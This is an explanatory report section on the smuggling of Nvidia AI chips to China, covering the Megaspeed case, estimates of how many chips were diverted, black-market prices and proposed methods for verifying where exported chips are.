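### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is a much less certain case. By late November 2026 nobody had charged it with a crime, and the American government had not publicly identified any of its chips as having reached China. According to press reports cited by C4ADS, it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that it rented much of that hardware to the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

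The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade for diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) describes what happened next, based on a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. That month, American agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-use check and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

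Senator Tom Cotton publicly asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed in October 2025, when an investigation was already under way. His letter, in SWARK Today's *Senator Cotton Requests Investigation into Megaspeed for Skirting U.S. Export Laws* (2025), describes Megaspeed as a spin-off of 7Road, which he calls a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. C4ADS writes only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

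Megaspeed's ownership could matter even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply controlled AI chips to a company headquartered in China, even for delivery elsewhere. If Megaspeed was really such a company, its purchases could have been illegal from the start.

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof of diversion. Megaspeed says it "conducts legitimate and lawful business" (Free Press Journal, *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*). The company has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. One of the other six, Apex Enterprise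 Solutions, reportedly belongs to Alibaba, which says Apex never diverted restricted chips. Singapore is still investigating, and its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said he did not want the country "to be used and abused as a conduit".

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. Most of them are made in Taiwan, and the department left out a designation it has used to extend such listings to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already applies American controls to advanced AI chips made anywhere in the world. This seems right, since Morrison Foerster confirms that the November changes left that rule's worldwide scope in place. Officials will also presume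 that they should refuse any licence for Megaspeed, whereas other companies in Singapore may still get one.

### Purchases by Chinese universities

C4ADS searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of multimillion-dollar contracts with companies that lacked credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.

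American export controls apply to the people who sell and ship the chips, so those supplying China have to lie about the destination. But a Chinese university that buys the chips may see little reason to leave them out of its records. These records are therefore unusually direct evidence that a restricted chip reached China, although they may not show how it got there.

Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, at the usual eight per server. A research group could do a lot with them, but they are too few to train a leading AI model. The finding is more useful as evidence of who has the chips than of how many have reached China. Other researchers have tried to estimate that number by different methods.

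### What exposed each case

The table lists the evidence that has become public, which isn't always what first made investigators suspicious. Any of the criminal cases could have started with a tip from an employee or a rival dealer, and prosecutors often have good reason to keep an informant's role secret.

| Case | Evidence that exposed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lui | Bank records, emails and shipping papers | About two and a half years from the alleged arrival of 27 servers in China to his arrest |
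| ALX Solutions | Export declarations compared with payments | A year at most from the last shipment described to the charges |
| Super Micro | Surveillance footage and the group's dealings; the known inspections met dummy servers | About 10 months from the $510 million in shipments to the charges, and 29 months from the start of the scheme |
| Operation Gatekeeper | A federal investigation that led to seizures | Some hardware seized before it reached the end user |
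| Megaspeed | Commerce Department monitoring, then Nvidia's sales records | Up to two years from its first large imports to the investigation; no diversion proved |
| 50 shipments through Asia | Trade data that C4ADS analysed | Between about eight months and more than three years |
| Chinese universities | Government records that C4ADS analysed | Between about seven and 14 months from purchase to publication |

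The table lists no transfer discovered by a customs officer. This fits the route, since the exporters had little to hide at the first border. The table also shows no successful company checks. Super Micro's compliance staff planned an inspection, but a company co-founder was allegedly working against them.

Financial records were important in both Californian cases. Smugglers can repackage a server and change its label, but somebody in China still has to pay for it, and the payments leave records at banks that had no part in the scheme. The same was true of the weapons programmes that bought through front companies. With chips, however, a government can search for patterns in sales while they are still going on, as the Commerce Department did with Megaspeed in 2024. Even so, the department did not put the company on the Entity List until November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said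 his own department had wanted it there for months.

Journalists and independent researchers also helped uncover transfers. Reporters traced Megaspeed's imports and named OBON, and C4ADS found the 50 shipments and 56 university chips without a search warrant. But they can see only what somebody has recorded accurately.

The delays matter because newer AI chips quickly surpass older ones. The H100 came out in 2022 and was no longer Nvidia's most advanced chip when the authorities arrested Lui in October 2026. If the allegations are true, his Chinese customer had by then had the 27 servers for more than half the time since the chip's release, including the period when the servers were most valuable.

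### The dispute over Nvidia's checks

Some government officials complain that Nvidia should have noticed earlier, and their main example is OBON. According to Engadget, they told Bloomberg that OBON lacked the data-centre capacity, about 100 megawatts, that it would have needed for the servers it bought. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, so a new one of that size would have been well known in the industry.

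The officials' figure is plausible. At the price in the Lui case, $2.5 billion would buy about 9,000 servers. A server with eight H100s can draw around 10 kilowatts, so 9,000 of them could draw about 90 megawatts, not counting cooling.

Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans in a friendly country are "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared". It added that start-ups can use its servers to raise money and obtain data-centre space, and that American companies follow the law as it is, not as critics wish it were. No prosecutor has accused Nvidia of helping smugglers.

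The reply explains why a young company might order servers before it had somewhere to put them, but it is less convincing for a company that kept buying until it had $2.5 billion worth. Under the Commerce Department's 2025 guidance, OBON's lack of capacity was a warning sign, and it needed ten times the capacity that calls for extra scrutiny. In Nvidia's defence, some of the purchases came before that guidance, and Super Micro, as the seller, had the first duty to ask where the servers were going. But if Super Micro's co-founder was part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege, it would have been especially useful for Nvidia to ask independently.

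Daniel Remler, who formerly led AI policy at the State Department, said he had never had "a straight answer" about how so many chips could go to Southeast Asia without serving customers in China. Much of the explanation may be that Chinese companies rented the use of chips there, which most companies thought was legal at the time. In those cases, Nvidia would not have been ignoring smuggling, but it would still have been supplying Chinese companies through a gap in the rules.

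Both sides can cite the Megaspeed case. Nvidia stopped selling to the company 17 months before the government put it on the Entity List, but only after investigators had asked for the sales records. The case became more awkward for Nvidia on 12 November 2026, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid reports of a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation). American officials suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, and no court has found it to be true. Nvidia's board announced a new committee to oversee export-control compliance and reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November.

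Sun's guilty plea makes it very hard for Jensen Huang to maintain, as he had for years, that there was no evidence of chips being smuggled to China. Someone was evidently still willing to pay for smuggled Nvidia hardware in 2025, although Nvidia has also argued that Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle it because Huawei's chips have improved.

In the cases that prosecutors have described, freight companies moved the machines, so smugglers did not have to carry them past customs officers. This weakens an argument that Huang once used to support his view. According to HeadTopics, he pointed out that one of Nvidia's newer systems weighed nearly 1.8 tonnes and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack.

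## How many AI chips have been smuggled to China?

Smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand AI chips into China by the end of 2025. Totals like this are estimates, because nobody has counted the chips. Documents that identify particular chips cover very few, such as the 56 that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities.

The most detailed estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI. Its central figure is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. An older A100 counts as about a third of one, and a newer B200 as about two and a half.

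Smuggling AI chips into China involves diverting them from lawful sales elsewhere and supplying them to users inside the country. Investigators and reporters see part of each step, so researchers can estimate the total number of smuggled chips in two ways.

Counts of smuggled chips start in 2024. Gregory Allen told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, when the United States tightened its export controls. His industry sources said that large operations were under way by early 2024.

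### Counting from the export side

Epoch AI began with 12 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone to China or disappeared. It left out attempts known to have failed. The cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 111,000, so the other ten cases make up about a tenth of the total.

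The study then reduced its estimate to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China. For Super Micro, it assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers arrived. For Megaspeed, it counted anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips that seemed to be missing. It then subtracted roughly another fifth for errors in the reporting as a whole.

Finally, it divided the result by a detection rate (the share of all smuggling that has been discovered), with a median of about 25 per cent. This rate can be much higher than the share of chips that the authorities seize, because catching a smuggler once may reveal years of earlier shipments.

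A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. Three-quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of Megaspeed's and all of the rest come to about 192,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth leaves 154,000, and dividing by 0.25 gives a little over 600,000. Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain number and calculates the total, to see how the totals vary. It got a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

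### The detection rate

The table keeps the 154,000 from the rough calculation and changes only the detection rate.

| Share of smuggling that has come to light | Implied total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 33% | 460,000 |
| 60% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The same cases fit totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI's main text gives the rate a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives a range of 10 to 60 per cent with a median of 24.5 per cent. The model probably used the footnote's range, because its median is what a lognormal distribution would give, and the study used that distribution for the number of sellers. The median of a lognormal distribution is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, which is 24.5 per cent for 10 to 60 per cent and 28 per cent for 10 to 80 per cent.

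The study bases the median on detection rates for other crimes, citing 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It argues that these are better comparisons than drug smuggling because diverting chips involves financial fraud. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since chip smugglers also leave invoices and bank transfers, as in the Californian cases.

But a tax office has legal power over the people it audits, while much of the chip trade takes place in countries where American officials have no such power. BIS is also short of money. It had $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls, while *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers made $140 million from just three reported cases. Both points suggest a detection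 rate below 25 per cent. The rates for tax evasion and fraud must also be estimates, since nobody has a full count of undetected fraud.

The study may also have missed cases because it appeared only four months after the period it covers, and some take years to emerge. Its list does not include Greg Lui's alleged shipments, because agents arrested him six months later. At the price of his 27 servers, $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s, which would add 3 per cent to the alleged total.

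The detection rate also has to measure the share of computing capacity found, not the share of smugglers. Suppose investigators have found the two largest schemes but only a tenth of the small ones. The ten known small cases, with about 30,000 H100-equivalents, would then represent about 300,000, and the total before any discounts would be about 550,000. Investigators would have found more than half of the smuggled capacity while missing most of the smugglers. But if another scheme as large as Super Micro's remains undetected, the rate could be much lower.

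### Counting from the Chinese market

The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Chinese law does not forbid selling these chips, so dealers advertise, which makes the estimate possible. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, but its reporters spoke to only 25 of them. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to only 11.

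Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers operated in 2024, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips that year. If 75 sellers averaged 2,000 chips, for example, they would sell 150,000. The study also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through sellers and that users arrange the rest themselves. Including those chips would raise the total in this example to about 183,000.

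For 2025, the model uses a wider range of 20 to 200 sellers because less information was available about their number. It also allows for much larger sellers from April to July of that year, when the United States restricted Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times had reported that one company, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period. The model allows sellers' sales to rise and fall together, because treating them as unrelated would make the total look too certain. Its median total for both years is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

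This method can count chips twice if dealers sell to one another or advertise the same stock. When a Washington Post reporter asked for a server in Shenzhen in November 2026, the seller made a few calls before quoting a price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. CNAS found 132 online listings whose stated stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

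Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging the random draws from both models, with more weight on the export side. This gave the median of 660,000 and a low end of 290,000, which is higher than either method's low end. Averaging narrows the interval because errors in one model can cancel errors in the other. That works less well if both models are wrong for the same reason, and they share evidence. Five of the 12 export cases also appear in the list of sales in China, and some of the servers the Financial Times saw for sale may have come from the Super Micro scheme.

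The study calls it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000, but its interval leaves a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 290,000.

### How the other estimates compare

CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had sent about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Its model has two routes. In one, shell companies buy small numbers of chips from resellers abroad. In the other, real cloud companies buy in bulk from server makers and send some of the chips on to China.

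*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, used a similar simulation for 2025. The table converts between chips and H100-equivalents using the Epoch AI study's figures and shows 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
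| ChinaTalk, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is 30 per cent higher than ChinaTalk's in number of chips and 54 per cent higher in computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. The gap in computing capacity is wider because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200.

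ChinaTalk gives a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. This includes the CNAS figure of 140,000 chips, with each counted as an H100, although about a third were probably A100s. With the conversion in the table, the total would be about 415,000. Fernholz's news article *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* makes a larger error. It credits Epoch AI with an estimate of about two million chips, more than four times its actual figure of 466,000.

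The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based its model of sellers partly on the same CNAS work and thanked the researchers behind both earlier estimates for their feedback. All three rely on much of the same journalism. A single new case can also change the results substantially. When the Super Micro indictment became public, ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

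### Chips that may not have reached China

Most of the alleged total had not been proven when Epoch AI published its study in April 2026. A plea deal supported the claim that 1,776 H100s had reached China, but this was less than 1 per cent of the total. Ting-Wei Sun's guilty plea in October has since strengthened the Super Micro case.

Megaspeed is the large entry with the weakest evidence. According to Bloomberg, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at another site. The rough calculation divides by 25 per cent, which multiplies any mistake in the case list by four. Leaving out the missing GPUs lowers the total from 610,000 to about 430,000, and counting them all raises it to 790,000.

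At least part of some known shipments reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, of which 74 reached China. ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* reports that Bloomberg found documents in which a Chinese company pledged 193 servers in Shanghai as security for loans. Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company on Epoch AI's list, had bought 22 of them. At eight chips per server, this confirms that 176 of the roughly 10,000 chips in the Aperia entry reached China.

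Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. The $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 90,000 H100s at the price in the Lui case. Such gaps can have lawful causes. For example, goods may go through Hong Kong, leading the two countries to record different trading partners. But smuggling would likely produce a gap in this direction, because smugglers have to lie to officials outside China but not to Chinese customs.

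### Nvidia's denials

Nvidia long disputed that its chips were being smuggled to China. Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of diversion, according to a Bloomberg report of 17 May 2025 linked in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Three months earlier, Singapore had arrested the chief executive of Aperia, which had been an Nvidia partner, on a charge of defrauding server suppliers, which he denies.

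In July 2025 Nvidia still maintained that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and added that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Head Topics' *Nvidia AI Chips Still Reach China Despite US Export Controls* reports that Nvidia later told The Information it had seen no evidence of smuggling and called such claims "far-fetched", apparently in response to a December 2025 article about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

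Nvidia knows more about its customers than outsiders do, so its denials would carry some weight if it had published the sales and inspection records behind them. By November 2026, it was investigating its own compliance with export controls. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump urged the company to continue the investigation and said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

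### Black-market prices and the evidence for 2026

None of the three estimates covers 2026. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, claimed in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China in recent years. Tom's Hardware converts this to 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by dividing by the power rating of a single chip. If the figure is for whole servers, at about 10 kilowatts each, the total would be closer to 1.2 million chips. Even that is above the top of Epoch AI's interval for 2024 and 2025, about 1.1 million chips. SemiAnalysis did not publish the number or mix of chips, so its claim is hard to check. The B200 conversion seems too high, since 1.5 million B200s would have the computing power of about 3.75 million H100s, more than ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing capacity China can use.

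Prices are better documented. The table shows what a server with eight of Nvidia's most powerful available chips cost on the Chinese black market.

| Date | Chip | Price in China | Compared with the US price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | B200 | $489,000 | About 1.5 times |
| Late 2025 | B300 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | About the same |
| April 2026 | B300 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | Nearly twice |
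| June 2026 | B300 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | Two to three times |
| Around 1 December 2026 | B300 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | 2.5 to 6 times |

The first price comes from PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion*. The next two come from The Next Web (2026), which gives an American list price of about $550,000. The June price comes from Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, and TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* puts the American price at about $400,000. For December, Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) gives an American price of $770,000 to $1.2 million, but an expert quoted by the Washington Post estimated it at $500,000 to $600,000, so the range in the last row is wide.

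In late 2025 banned servers apparently sold in China for little more than the US price, which suggests that smugglers were meeting much of the demand. Prices began to rise early in 2026 and rose faster after the Super Micro arrests in March. Industry sources blamed the crackdown and strong demand, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. China had also held up lawfully approved chips at customs. By June even servers with five-year-old A100s had tripled in price.

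According to The Insider's *WP*, a Shenzhen dealer said a B300 server had cost $2 million two months before the Washington Post's visit. Much of the price rise therefore came before the November rule on renting chips abroad. That rule probably pushed prices up further by sending customers back to the black market. A worldwide shortage cannot explain the latest increase, because the cost of renting a B300 in the United States fell by about 7 per cent between October and late November.

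The same money buys far fewer chips than it used to, though prices cannot show how many still get through. A billion dollars would have bought about 2,000 B200 servers in July 2025 but only about 330 B300 servers in December 2026. One dealer told the South China Morning Post, as cited by Freedom Bunker, that B300 servers had long been out of stock, even for rent.

### A third of China's computing capacity

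Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Lawful imports and Chinese production supplied roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The interval for smuggled chips, 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, therefore gives a share of 19 to 57 per cent.

The smuggled share also depends on what the total includes. ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents are a quarter of the capacity it counts inside China, but 16 per cent once it adds the roughly one million that Chinese companies rent abroad. The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much capacity China's AI industry needs and reaches almost the same total, 2.8 million. This makes the total slightly more credible but does not show how much of it was smuggled. For 2024 alone, CNAS estimated that smuggled chips supplied 10 per cent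 of the capacity China acquired for training AI models, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

A third would be a very large leak, about as much computing capacity as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. Chinese companies may not have been able to use it as well as xAI could, because many of the chips were sold in small batches and Nvidia does not service them.

But that 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and the controls also limited what China could buy lawfully. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. At the price in the Lui case, that money would have bought about 510,000 H100s. The comparison somewhat overstates the loss because, as ChinaTalk points out, the H20 runs finished models better than its rating suggests.

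Changes in American policy can affect China's computing capacity as much as smuggling does. The Trump administration has approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, almost twice as many as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. If China lets the approved chips in, the smuggled share of its computing capacity could fall even if smuggling continues at the same rate.

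## Can chips be tracked after they have left the exporter?

A border search cannot show where AI chips will go next. To verify the declared destination, someone has to check the buyer or the data centre where the chips are supposed to be running.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe ten such checks that could start within about a year. They rate each one by how reliably it would catch three kinds of offender: well-resourced organisations linked to a state, companies that buy through intermediaries, and brokers whose business is supplying forbidden customers. "High" means all of these offenders would find the check difficult to evade, "medium" means a sophisticated one could evade it, and "low" means one with moderate resources could defeat it alone. They based the ratings on their own judgment and did not test any of the methods.

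| Method | What the checker does | Authors' rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a random sample of chips through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records | Low | Smugglers can forge papers |
| Site visit | Counts chips and reads serial numbers in the data centre | High | Slow and expensive |
| Fixed cameras | Watches the data centre from a distance | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
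| Guided video tour | Directs staff with a camera around the building | Medium | Staged or synthetic video |
| Random return request | Tells the owner to send in a particular chip at short notice | High | Needs a register of who owns which chip |
| Reply delay | Times a chip's reply to a server at a known location | High | Works only while the chip is running and connected |
| Stricter customer checks | Investigates the buyer's owners before the sale | Medium | Cannot follow the chip afterwards |
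| Audits of customer checks | Confirms that the seller investigated its customers properly | Medium | Sellers may leave customers out of their reports |
| Comparison with the buyer's business | Compares the declared use with company records | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
| Audits of rented computing | Adds up the computing that a cloud company supplies to each customer | Medium | Customers can divide their work among several companies |

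### Papers and customers

Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, some through server makers and some through distributors, who mostly supply many small resellers. To trace a chip, an auditor compares the export declaration, invoice and any licence with the carrier's tracking data and the records of the warehouse that received the goods. Tracing every chip would be far too much work, and an American auditor may be unable to obtain a foreign reseller's records. The most revealing documents for Greg Lui's 27 servers would have been those for the alleged journey from Malaysia to China.

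The law also limits how far a manufacturer has to investigate. American rules still bind a foreign company that resells the chips, but Nvidia is responsible for the resale only if it knew the company planned to divert them. Nvidia must ask questions when it sees warning signs and may not deliberately avoid finding out. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document tracing is most useful for confirming that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not themselves selling to forbidden customers.

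Sellers already collect basic information about their customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that in high-risk cases they also identify the buyer's ultimate owners, directors and data-centre addresses, and compare the names with the US government's lists of restricted companies. Commercial services can automate much of this by searching company registers. Such a search might have raised questions about Megaspeed's ownership before the company imported billions of dollars' worth of chips. But a search is only as reliable as the registers it uses, and it can't show what an apparently respectable buyer later does with the chips.

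Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July 2026, export rules did not directly cover cloud access. The November rule on renting chips abroad has since changed that, making audits of rented computing more relevant. Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chips each customer used and for how long, which an auditor could examine. A customer who rented a little from each of several companies could still stay below a limit unless the companies shared information.

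### Site visits, cameras and returned chips

An inspector who visits a data centre needs to know which chips should be there. BIS's shipment records show the total a company has received over time, but not what should be in a particular building today. Foreign data centres in one BIS preapproval programme must keep inventories and report twice a year. Elsewhere, an inspector may still notice that a building is too small for the number of chips its owner has bought.

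In response to the dummy servers in the Super Micro case, Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of the staff they meet, check labels for tampering and make sure the equipment works. Inspectors can also verify a chip's identity while it is switched on, using a secret key stored in its hardware that can't be copied onto a label. Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for site visits is reasonable only if inspectors do some of these checks.

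Cameras are cheaper than repeated visits. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors once installed remote-controlled cameras at Iraq's test stands for missile engines. But a company could now replace the picture with AI-generated video. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and using cameras that sign their footage. If a data centre can't install fixed cameras, an auditor could direct an employee around it by video link and ask them to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

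BIS could also check chips remotely by picking serial numbers at random from a register and giving the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Operators are used to removing chips, because some of them fail. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 A100s and H100s, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. Meeting a two-day deadline does not by itself prove that a chip was in the country when the request arrived, so owners would also have to use an established courier. BIS has no such register yet, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

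An inspector or a return programme can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner has diverted a fraction *f* of its chips, the chance that *n* random checks include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Thirty checks therefore have about a 96 per cent chance of finding a missing chip if a tenth are gone, but only a 26 per cent chance if one in a hundred is gone. Random checks should work well against a buyer that sends on most of what it receives, as OBON allegedly did, and less well against one that diverts an occasional server.

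### Who would pay for the checks

The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027. This covers the whole bureau, so it is not comparable with the $55 million a year that BIS had for enforcement. The request is less than a fifth of what one buyer in the Super Micro case spent on servers. Avellar and Grunewald think it would still leave BIS short of resources, and they describe the bureau's technology as outdated.

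Some proposals favor tracking methods that exporters or private auditors could carry out. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would accredit the auditors and collect their reports on an online platform, but neither the accreditation system nor the platform exists yet. Auditors whom the exporter chooses and pays would also have a reason to overlook problems, so BIS would still need staff to repeat some of the inspections.

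The cheapest arrangement would combine a continuous automatic check, video follow-ups by an auditor when a result looks odd, and visits by BIS for only the most suspicious cases. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the automatic check measure how long chips take to reply to a message.

### How a reply limits a chip's distance

A server at a known location sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a message signed with its secret key, and the server checks the signature and how long the reply took. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, a reply after *t* milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

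Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and receives a reply 4 milliseconds later. The chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. It is probably within 400 kilometres, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 milliseconds through fibre.

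A slow reply shows much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be next door to the server on a congested network. Cables rarely run straight, and every router and computer on the way adds some delay, so the measurement gives only a maximum distance. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance of each of them, but the area can still be large.

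Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to a Tech Times article relayed in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too imprecise to distinguish neighbouring data centres, and it may not even distinguish countries, since parts of Malaysia are less than 20 miles from Singapore. It would usually be enough to show that a chip is not in mainland China. It does not show who is using the chip, so a Chinese company could rent it over the internet without affecting the result.

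A chip in a warehouse or shipping crate has no power or network connection, so it can't reply to messages. Delay measurements therefore can't locate chips during the period when most of the alleged diversions happened. Chips that go straight from a Malaysian warehouse to a data centre in China may never reply to a message.

The lack of a signal from a chip could still be useful if owners had to register their chips and report regularly. If such a rule had applied to the 27 servers in the Lui case, BIS might have asked within weeks why none of them had been switched on. But many honest buyers keep chips in storage while they wait for a building or a power connection, so a missing signal would justify sending an inspector but wouldn't prove smuggling.

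### The lack of field tests

No field test with published error rates seems to exist. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay method has worked on H100s, but give no accuracy figures. Their high rating is therefore a prediction about a method that nobody has yet used to enforce export controls.

The main technical difficulty is that reply times vary even when a chip is where its owner says it is. The server has to allow for the slowest normal reply to avoid wrongly flagging compliant owners, and in fibre each extra millisecond of allowance adds about 100 kilometres of uncertainty. An operator can try to exploit that allowance to make a distant chip look closer.

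*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing the variation by putting a 5G radio in the same package as the processor. The replies would then go directly to a private 5G cell that a licensed mobile operator runs at each approved site, bypassing the owner's computers and network. In the paper's simulations, the gap between the fastest replies and the time limit was 2.6 milliseconds, compared with 39 for ordinary 5G. At 100 kilometres per millisecond, that cuts the uncertainty from about 3,900 kilometres to 260.

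Each time the chip passed the test, it would also receive a short-lived permit, which it would need to keep computing. About one honest reply in 1,000 would arrive too late, so a single failure would only pause the chip until its next successful reply. The system would flag the chip only after nine failures in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, an honest chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching nine.

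These results all come from a simulation with a single chip in an otherwise empty cell, whereas a real data centre would have hundreds or thousands. The researchers have not simulated some parts of the design, including the check that the chip is connected to a genuine cell. Manufacturers would also have to build the radio into new chips, so the design could not help track chips already in use.

### Nvidia's own software

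In December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Data centres could choose whether to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that this might limit the software's value against smugglers, who would presumably not install it.

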